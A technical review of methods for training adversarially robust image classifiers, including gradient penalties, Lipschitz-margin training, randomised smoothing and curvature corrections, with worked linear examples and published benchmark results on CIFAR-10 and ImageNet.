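# Training robust classifiers without solving the worst-case problem: gradient penalties, Lipschitz limits and injected noise

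## Robust classification and the worst-case problem

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. A network trained this way can be very accurate on ordinary test images and still misclassify slightly altered copies that a person would label easily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection by at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and a classifier that resists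 them is adversarially robust.

Making "slightly altered" precise requires a norm, which measures the size of a change δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size that the classifier must withstand. Most papers use either the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets used on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the maximum norm (each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by up to 8) and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 in the maximum norm. These budgets are conventions, and a norm is only a rough measure of what people notice, but it makes results comparable.

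Suppose that inputs x and labels y come from some probability distribution. The robust risk of a classifier f is the probability that some change within the budget makes it wrong:

R(f) = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which f mislabels x + δ )

Since δ = 0 counts as a change, the robust risk is never below the ordinary error rate. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, gives another way to write the same quantity: take the largest 0-1 loss within the budget around each input, then average over inputs. Finding the best classifier is then a minimax problem:

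min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum corresponds to attacking a given classifier at a given input, and the outer minimum to training the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their account of robustness on this problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and traced the problem's form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1940s.

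Gradient methods cannot handle the 0-1 loss, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so training uses a surrogate loss instead. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The substitution works for ordinary training because the surrogate, suitably scaled, lies above the 0-1 loss, so pushing it down pushes the error down too. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this argument fails when the loss is maximized over changes to the input. Suppose there are ten classes and two candidate changes. Under the first change, the correct class gets probability 0.11, one rival gets 0.09 and the others get 0.10 each, so the label is still right, and the cross-entropy is about 2.2. Under the second, the correct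 class gets 0.49 and a single rival gets 0.51, so the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. A search for the highest cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, which is harmless, and misses the second, which is an adversarial example.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search for a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, performs gradient ascent on the loss. When the change is measured in the maximum norm, PGD works as follows.

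1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, reset it to the nearest allowed value.
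5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

One round is x′ = Π( x + α sign(∇L(x)) ), where x is now the current point, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point, and Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full size ε from the original input.

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then makes an ordinary parameter update on the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, all on the 0–255 scale. Each update therefore took eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% under the seven-step attack it had trained against, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

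Results have improved a great deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at the 8/255 budget. But the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's models for that budget still averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

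A network's loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, so PGD's inner search may stop at a poor one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. Such networks can compute any Boolean formula, so a method that always decided whether an adversarial example exists could also decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Finding robust parameters is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be strictly harder than NP, even when robustness is required at only a single input. The extra difficulty comes from having to determine whether parameters exist for which *every* allowed change leaves the label the same.

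Both results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks constructed for the purpose, so they don't show how hard the search is on networks people train. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that it may be easier on such networks than the worst case suggests. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

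A second problem is that the outer step may not reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a result on differentiating a maximum, to justify updating the network at the altered input, though they noted that its exact conditions do not hold for their networks. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) then gave a counterexample to the corollary behind this justification. It showed that even when the inner maximum is solved perfectly, the gradient there can point in a direction that raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Practitioners also rarely solve the inner problem well, usually stopping the search early, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a clearly suboptimal inner solution can mislead the update.

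Finally, when an attack fails to change the prediction, the network is not necessarily robust at that input, because the attack may have been too weak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore separates attacks from certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. It can err only by failing to cover an input that is safe.

### Three ways round the search

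One way to avoid the search is to approximate the loss near x by a linear function, using the first-order Taylor expansion L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ. The maximum of this approximation over a ball of radius ε is L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\*, where the star marks the dual norm, explained with the example below. One can then train on the FGSM change, which attains this maximum when the ball is defined by the maximum norm, or add the gradient's norm to the loss as a gradient penalty. Either method replaces a search of many steps with one extra gradient computation. However, the approximation is good only close to x, and a network's loss can curve at distances well below ε.

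Another way is to limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks limited in this way, shows that if the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M, the input must move at least M/(√2 L) in the Euclidean norm before the lead can vanish. The √2 enters because the margin is a difference of two scores, which can move in opposite directions. Training has to produce both a large margin and a small constant, because an ordinary network may have a huge margin at x and lose it a tiny distance away, while a network with a small constant that is trained without regard to its margins yields certificates that are correct but close to zero. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), an early method, estimates an upper bound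 on the constant during training and requires margins large enough to match it.

The third family of methods adds random noise to the input or to the network's weights or activations, instead of using a worst-case change. Training on noisy images alone does little. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel during training, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, against 17.9% after training on FGSM examples themselves. They argue that random changes point in no particular direction and on average leave a weighted sum of the pixels unchanged. Noise is more useful at prediction time. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a robustness certificate for this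 method that depends only on how often the network predicts the leading classes. The method works for any classifier, but Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that it usually takes around 2,000 runs of the network per input.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, all three approaches give the right answer. For example, suppose a classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, returns the sign of the score w·x, where w = (3, 4). The input x = (1, 1), with correct label +1, has score 3 + 4 = 7. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so the prediction stays +1 as long as w·δ is above −7.

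How far a change of size ε can lower the score depends on the norm. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual: the best δ points along w, which gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. In the maximum norm every coordinate can move by a full unit at once, so the best δ is (1, 1), and the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. A change of size ε lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖\*, and the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm:

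- Euclidean norm: 7/5 = 1.4, reached by δ = (−0.84, −1.12).
- Maximum norm: 7/7 = 1, reached by δ = (−1, −1).

The two dual norms are close with two coordinates but diverge as the number of coordinates grows. For n weights of equal size, the sum of absolute values is √n times the Euclidean norm, a factor of 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Tiny changes to many pixels can therefore add up to a large change in the classifier's output. A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered by 0.25 per pixel.

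The first-order Taylor expansion of the score is exact because the score is linear, so the worst score within the budget is 7 − 5ε in the Euclidean norm and 7 − 7ε in the maximum norm. FGSM finds the worst change in a single step. Expanding the *loss* instead of the score still gives the right direction, but the estimate is inexact because the loss is curved. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, and ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm, the true worst-case loss is about 0.030, while the first-order estimate is about 0.004, roughly seven times too small.

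The Lipschitz bound gives the same distance. In the Euclidean norm, the score changes by at most 5 per unit change in the input, so the distance is 7/5 = 1.4. This calculation has no factor of √2 because there is only one score. Splitting the score s into two outputs, s/2 and −s/2, lowers the Lipschitz constant to 5/√2 but leaves the margin at 7, so the formula with √2 also gives 1.4.

The noise route adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x. The score becomes 7 + 5σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. It stays positive with probability p = Φ(7/(5σ)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With two classes, the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues is σΦ⁻¹(p). Substituting p gives σ · 7/(5σ) = 1.4, so the radius doesn't depend on the noise level. The classifier picks the correct class in 99.7% of draws at σ = 0.5 and only 75.8% at σ = 2, but the radius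 is the same. Cohen and colleagues proved this for every two-class linear classifier. It holds because the classifier that makes their bound tight is itself linear.

The methods no longer agree when the score is nonlinear. For example, suppose that along a single input coordinate u, the score is 2 at u = 0 and has slope −1 between −1 and 1, slope −10 to the right of 1, and slope +10 to the left of −1. The score is then positive from −1.3 to 1.1, so the true distance from u = 0 to the boundary is 1.1. The gradient at 0 predicts a distance of 2, which is far too large because it doesn't account for the steeper slope beyond u = 1. The Lipschitz constant is 10, which gives a radius of 2/10 = 0.2 that is safe but much smaller than necessary. Smoothing certifies a radius of about 1.04 with σ = 0.5 and about 0.73 with σ = 1, so the noise level now matters. These radii apply to the smoothed classifier,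 not the original one.

### What the shortcuts leave open

A substitute for the worst-case problem must be easier to compute, but it must also lead to a classifier with low robust risk. A classifier that gives every input the same label has zero input gradient and a Lipschitz constant of zero, and noise on the input never changes its output. But if the two classes are equally common, its robust risk is one half. Each method therefore has to balance its penalty or noise against a loss that penalizes wrong labels, and it is not obvious that the best balance gives the lowest robust risk.

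In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020, later reissued in corrected form), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama listed Taylor approximation, Lipschitz regularisation and noise injection, and wrote that nobody knew whether these methods minimise the robust 0-1 excess risk. Excess risk is the gap between a classifier's robust risk and the lowest that any classifier of the same kind can reach. (They describe the noise as going into the model's parameters, but Cohen and colleagues, whom they cite for it, add it to the input.) A method that is guaranteed to minimise the robust risk when its training objective is minimised is called consistent. Their own analysis works with calibration, the version of that guarantee at each single input. They carried it out for linear classifiers, whose robust 0-1 loss has an unusually simple formula that general networks lack. If w has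 length 1, the loss in the Euclidean norm is 1 exactly when the score multiplied by the label is at most ε.

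## Penalising the gradient of the loss

FGSM training and the gradient penalty both use a linear approximation of the loss, and they do nearly the same thing when the perturbation budget is small.

### The first-order estimate

The estimate of the worst-case loss is L(x) + ε‖g‖\*, where g is the input gradient ∇L(x). To first order, a change δ raises the loss by g·δ, so the reasoning is the same as for the weights w in the linear example. In the maximum norm, the worst change is δ = ε sign(g), which adds ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. In the Euclidean norm, the worst change points along g and adds ε times the Euclidean norm ‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that if we measure the change by the pth root of the sum of the pth powers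 of its entries' absolute values, we measure the gradient by the same formula with exponent q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This estimate leaves out the error of the linear approximation. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, keep it in. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all changes up to size ε, so that

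L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε).

To turn this into a distance, they use a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is negative exactly when the predicted label is correct. No change of size ε can then alter the label if the margin, −L(x), is at least ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε). A network is therefore safe at x if its margin is large, its gradient is small and its loss is close to linear. A gradient penalty acts directly only on the gradient, and robustness does not improve if training shrinks the margin in proportion. For example, dividing every score by ten divides both the gradient and the margin by ten but leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

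The piecewise-linear score from the previous section illustrates the error term. At u = 0 the margin is 2 and the gradient has size 1. The linear approximation is exact up to a distance of 1. Further left, the score falls at rate 10 while the approximation rises at rate 1, so the error grows at rate 11. The condition 2 ≥ ε + 11(ε − 1) holds up to ε = 1.083, very close to the true distance of 1.1. But Finlay and Oberman's ω takes the worst case over all inputs, including those next to a kink, which makes it 11ε. The guaranteed distance then falls to 2/12 ≈ 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.2 from the Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a real network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, so their bound is a heuristic and not a certificate, and they report that it fails on some test images.

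### An altered image or a penalty

FGSM training uses the linear approximation of the loss to find the worst change to the image, then computes the actual loss on the changed image. A gradient penalty instead uses the approximation to estimate the worst loss directly, without altering the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the FGSM loss. That mixture can be rewritten as

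½L(x) + ½L(x + ε sign(g)) = L(x) + ½[ L(x + ε sign(g)) − L(x) ].

To first order, the bracket equals ε‖g‖₁, so FGSM training penalises ‖g‖₁ with weight ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this correspondence for every norm. The two methods differ in how they treat the higher-order terms of the loss. FGSM training uses the actual loss at distance ε, though only in one direction, while the penalty depends only on the gradient at x.

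Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also checked the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks with penalties on ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂, with one-step attacks in the two matching norms, and with seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. A penalty and its matching attack gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at every strength. PGD did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability compared with the other methods. The choice between ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ also made little difference, because the two norms were nearly proportional across the trained networks. However, they measured vulnerability to perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is about six times as large, and a linear approximation can be much less accurate at that size.

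They also found that, for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialisation, ‖g‖₁ grows with the square root of the number of input pixels, almost regardless of architecture, so networks that take larger images start out more vulnerable. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty is applied only at training images, so it does not guarantee small gradients elsewhere.

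The penalty also fades as the network grows confident. For a logistic classifier with score s, weights w and correct label +1, the gradient norm is ‖w‖\*/(1 + eˢ). In the earlier linear example, with s = 7 and ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm, the penalty is only about 0.003. Goodfellow and colleagues regarded this kind of fading as an advantage over weight decay, which penalises large weights however large the margin. On MNIST they trained well on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, whereas even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and kept training error above 5%. The drawback is that a confident network can have a tiny loss gradient while its scores change quickly with the input.

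### From double backpropagation to a defence

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the penalty in 1991, before adversarial examples were discovered. They called it double backpropagation and intended it to help networks generalise to new data, reasoning that a small change to the input should not change the loss much. According to *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019), their formulas covered only networks with one hidden layer.

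After Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss to build attacks in 2014, several groups used the same idea for defence. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio penalised the derivatives of each layer that year. Uri Shaham and colleagues treated training as robust optimisation in 2015 and used the linear approximation for the inner maximum. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, then tested Drucker and LeCun's penalty on three collections of small images. Their networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, often better than adversarially trained networks did when the perturbations were large. They seemed vulnerable to FGSM, a weak attack, when the examples were made for them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later connected the penalty to FGSM training, which Ross and Doshi-Velez had not done.

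These papers are now mainly of historical interest. They established the method, but none made it competitive on large images at the usual budgets.

### Computing the penalty

Anyone using the method has to pick a norm, a weight and a way to differentiate the penalty.

The penalty should use the dual of the norm that measures the attack, written ‖g‖\*. This is ‖g‖₁ for attacks measured in the maximum norm and ‖g‖₂ for the Euclidean norm. Whether to square it depends on the model of the attacker. A hard limit of ε on the size of the attack gives the plain norm. Finlay and Oberman instead allow a change of any size r but subtract r²/(2κ) from the attacker's gain, so a larger κ favours larger changes. If the curvature of the loss is at most C, a change of size r raises the loss by at most r‖g‖\* + ½Cr². Subtracting r²/(2κ) and maximising over r gives (λ/2)‖g‖\*², with λ = κ/(1 − κC), provided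 that κ is below 1/C. This derivation assumes a twice-differentiable network, but the networks in their main experiments used ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero.

Theory suggests a weight of ε for the plain norm, but in practice people tune it. Ross and Doshi-Velez considered only weights that kept at least 97% of the accuracy on normal validation images, and chose among them by accuracy on FGSM examples transferred from other networks. Finlay and Oberman tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

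The remaining difficulty is that g is itself the result of backpropagation. To reduce ‖g‖, an optimiser needs to know how g changes when the parameters change. Double backpropagation computes this directly:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get g, keeping a record of every operation.
3. Compute the penalty from g and add it to the loss.
4. Backpropagate from this total to the parameters, going back through the recorded operations of step 2 as well.

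Finlay and Oberman found that this did not scale to large networks, and replaced it with a finite difference, which is the change in loss over a short step divided by the step's length. For the Euclidean norm, their algorithm repeats the following lines until the parameters converge.

1. Draw a batch of m labelled images.
2. For each image x, compute the input gradient g.
3. Set d = g/‖g‖₂, or d = 0 if the gradient is zero.
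4. Detach d, which means treating it as a constant from here on, so that no derivative passes through it.
5. Form a second image z = x + hd, where h is a small step. They used h = 0.01.
6. Average the ordinary loss L(x) over the batch.
7. Average the penalty ((L(z) − L(x))/h)² over the batch.
8. Multiply the average penalty by λ, add it to the average loss, and update the parameters by ordinary backpropagation.

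Detaching d makes no difference to first order. The norm ‖g‖₂ equals g·d, and because d already points in the direction that maximises g·d, turning it slightly leaves g·d unchanged. For attacks in the maximum norm, line 3 becomes d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input coordinates. The penalty then approximates ‖g‖₁²/N, so λ has to be N times larger to have the same effect as it would with ‖g‖₁² itself.

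The finite difference also measures some of the curvature between x and z, which an exact gradient norm would miss. Finlay and Oberman count this as a benefit, since their bound requires a small ω as well as a small gradient. One can view FGSM training as the same calculation without the square and with a much longer step, equal to the whole budget.

On CIFAR-10 networks, the finite difference was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other attacks, two of which do not rely on local gradients, and recorded the smallest change to each image that caused a misclassification. Their results in the maximum norm were as follows.

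| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

They called the penalty competitive with adversarial training. Training with it was clearly faster, but the network trained adversarially at 2/255 had lower error rates on all three measures. On ImageNet, where they had no adversarially trained network for comparison, the stronger penalty cut the error at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, counting a prediction as right if the correct class was among the top five. At 8/255 the error was still 95.93%. Training took 34 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary network.

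### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

The best result for a gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used the plain ‖g‖₁ penalty with double backpropagation, and trained only on unaltered images (apart from the usual augmentations). Their network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The objective was

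0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖g‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The division by σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values already divided by their standard deviation. Relative to the loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the Taylor expansion suggests. Training began from a network that had already learned ImageNet and ran for 100 epochs, with the penalty's weight rising gradually over the first five.

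For comparison, they trained the same architecture with three-step PGD, following the leading recipe at the time and also starting from a pretrained network. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and the compute used for each batch on the same eight GPUs. A pass is one run through the network, forwards or backwards.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
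| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

At the standard budget, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time per batch, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy nearly vanished at smaller budgets, though Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training aimed at a smaller budget might have done better there. At larger budgets, up to 32/255, the gap widened but stayed below ten percentage points under a 100-step PGD attack. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the loss's weight to match, raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

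Small gradients can make an attack fail without making the network robust, so a defence that works by shrinking gradients needs extra checks. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of iterations of the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks with different losses raised it by 0.08. The penalised network was 63.59% accurate against changes computed on the adversarially trained network, and about 54% accurate when the same attack was computed on the penalised network itself. If the gradients were masking adversarial examples, one would expect the transferred attack to succeed more often than the direct one. These checks make gradient masking unlikely, but 51.58% is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

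On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same method trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, to 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% clean accuracy. Three-step adversarial training reached 42.05% and 69.81%. Both AutoAttack accuracies are far below the 75.28% of the best model in Bunzel's comparison, so the penalty performs comparably to a plain form of adversarial training but not to the strongest models. On ImageNet, training with one-step attacks from a random start caused catastrophic overfitting, while training with the penalty did not.

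Measurements of the loss suggest that the remaining gap comes from its behaviour away from the clean images. At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks both have an average Euclidean gradient norm of 0.31, against 28.7 for the ordinary network. Their curvature is also about a million times lower than the ordinary network's, even though the penalty has no curvature term. But along the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature rise faster in the penalised network. Only adversarial training trains the network at points along that direction. Training the adversarially trained network for one more epoch, with the penalty applied at adversarial images, gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone.

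The location of the gradient matters as well as its size. In robust networks the gradient is concentrated on the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks it lies mostly away from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, with no penalty on its size, and got 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. They conclude that such alignment causes robustness. However, two similar objectives failed. Training with one did not converge, and training with the other satisfied the objective without making the network robust.

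### Why earlier attempts did badly

Most of the earlier networks used ReLU units, while Swin-B uses GeLU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input z by Φ(z). To test whether this mattered, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, another smooth function. They briefly fine-tuned all three versions because the swap had destroyed the accuracy, then trained each for 50 epochs with a gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training.

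| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Going from ReLU to GeLU added about one point to the robust accuracy of adversarial training and 23 points to that of the penalty.

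A single unit that computes a·max(0, wx + b) shows a likely reason. Its slope with respect to x is aw when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Lowering b far enough would turn the unit off and remove the slope, but the slope stays constant until it jumps at the switch. Its derivative with respect to b is therefore zero everywhere else, so gradient descent gets no signal to move b. It can reduce the slope only by shrinking a and w, which also weakens any contribution the unit makes to the right answer. With GeLU the slope changes gradually as b changes, so the optimiser can use all three parameters.

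*On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) found the same defect in networks that solve physical equations, whose training losses also contain derivatives with respect to the input. Automatic differentiation left out the jumps in the slope when differentiating it with respect to the parameters. Squaring the ReLU removed these jumps and fixed the faulty solutions. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) used GeLU for a related reason. One of its penalty terms uses second derivatives of the scores, and these derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

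Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. Etmann analysed the jumps in the loss surface and argued that they cause little trouble in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and Finlay and Oberman, obtained useful robustness from ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet comparison also used the same penalty weight for all three activations, so the ReLU network might have done better with a smaller weight. Even smooth networks collapsed if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes or if the learning rate started too high, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that these training problems may also have held back earlier work.

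### Penalising the Jacobian instead

A confident network can have a small loss gradient even when its scores change quickly with the input. One remedy is to penalise the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input coordinate. The loss gradient g is a weighted sum of the rows of J, and for the cross-entropy each weight has absolute value at most 1, so ‖g‖₁ ≤ ‖J‖₁, where ‖J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of J's entries. To first order, the worst-case loss over perturbations of maximum norm at most ε is therefore no more than L(x) + ε‖J‖₁.

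*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) derives this bound and its counterpart for the Euclidean norm, L(x) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. Both bounds apply to the linear approximation, so the true worst case can exceed them. They can also be much too high, because they sum the sensitivities of all the classes. Wu and Li therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, but the bound no longer holds when this factor is below 1.

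Their main result bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between the penalised loss on the training images and on new ones. The bound consists mostly of terms proportional to r√(P/n), where r is the average Jacobian norm on the training images, P the number of parameters and n the number of training images. A smaller Jacobian makes the bound smaller for both the ordinary loss and the penalty, which gives some theoretical support for penalising the Jacobian.

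The bound is very large in their MNIST experiment, which used a network with roughly 110,000 parameters and 1,000 training images. With the smallest ‖J‖₁ they report, 76.7, the bound on the complexity of the ordinary loss alone is more than 10,000, while random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The argument also has a gap for ReLU networks. The result requires that no unit switches on or off between the networks being compared, but Wu and Li make only the weaker assumption that no unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero. They state that a small change in the parameters then changes the Jacobian only slightly, which is not always true. At the input (1, 0), a unit with weights (0.001, 1) is on and has a Jacobian of about (0, 1), while a unit with weights (−0.001, 1) is off and has a Jacobian of (0, 0), even though their weights are almost identical and neither pre-activation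 is zero.

The penalty worked well in a small experiment. Under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy on test images from 70.3% to 88.7%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to 92.8%. This test was easy compared with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.25. The strongest penalty had a weight of 0.005, a sixth of the 0.03 in the bound.

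Jacobian penalties also require more computation than loss-gradient penalties. Computing J exactly takes a backward pass for every class, which is manageable for ten classes but not for the thousand in ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites the heavy computation as a reason to look for other ways of smoothing a network.

### Replications and rivals since 2024

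No other group seems to have repeated the ImageNet result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Related penalties have spread to other fields. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) penalises the Jacobian in networks that predict an agent's environment, and reports higher rewards when the images are noisy. *RobustVLA* (2025) penalises the squared gradient of a robot policy's log-probabilities with respect to its observations, with a cap on the penalty. Both papers address noise and disturbances, which are much milder than a worst-case change, so they add little evidence about robust risk.

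Johnson and Rim (2026) propose a more direct rival that avoids the input gradient in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They use the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear, up to a constant, as long as no unit switches on or off. For a layer's input vector z, they write the effect of all its ReLUs as z − v(v·z), where v is a vector of length 1 obtained from an ordinary forward pass. Tracing each v back to the input through the weights gives one sensitive direction per hidden layer, and training penalises the network's response along these directions.

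To test whether adversarial changes lie in those directions, Johnson and Rim removed the corresponding part from each change. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Training with the penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. It matched three-step adversarial training for changes up to 2% of the image's own Euclidean length, and 40-step training only up to 1.2%. Multi-step training does better beyond those limits, which they attribute to changes large enough to switch units and leave the region where the network is linear. The experiments cover only MNIST, and they do not claim that the method carries over to larger images.

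## Correcting for curvature

If the loss has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives the error of the linear approximation exactly:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the input gradient at x, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, at some point on the line from x to x + δ. The last term is the remainder, and Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε) is its largest possible value. Where the remainder is positive, the true loss is higher than the linear estimate, so L(x) + ε‖g‖\* can be lower than the worst-case loss. Because this estimate is not an upper bound, training can reduce it while the worst-case loss stays high.

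The remainder matters most for attacks in the maximum norm. With d input coordinates, an FGSM change has a Euclidean length of ε√d, or about 55ε for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). If no eigenvalue of H exceeds C, the remainder is at most ½Cε²d. Halving ε halves the linear term but quarters this bound, which is why one-step methods work well when ε is small and less well when it is larger.

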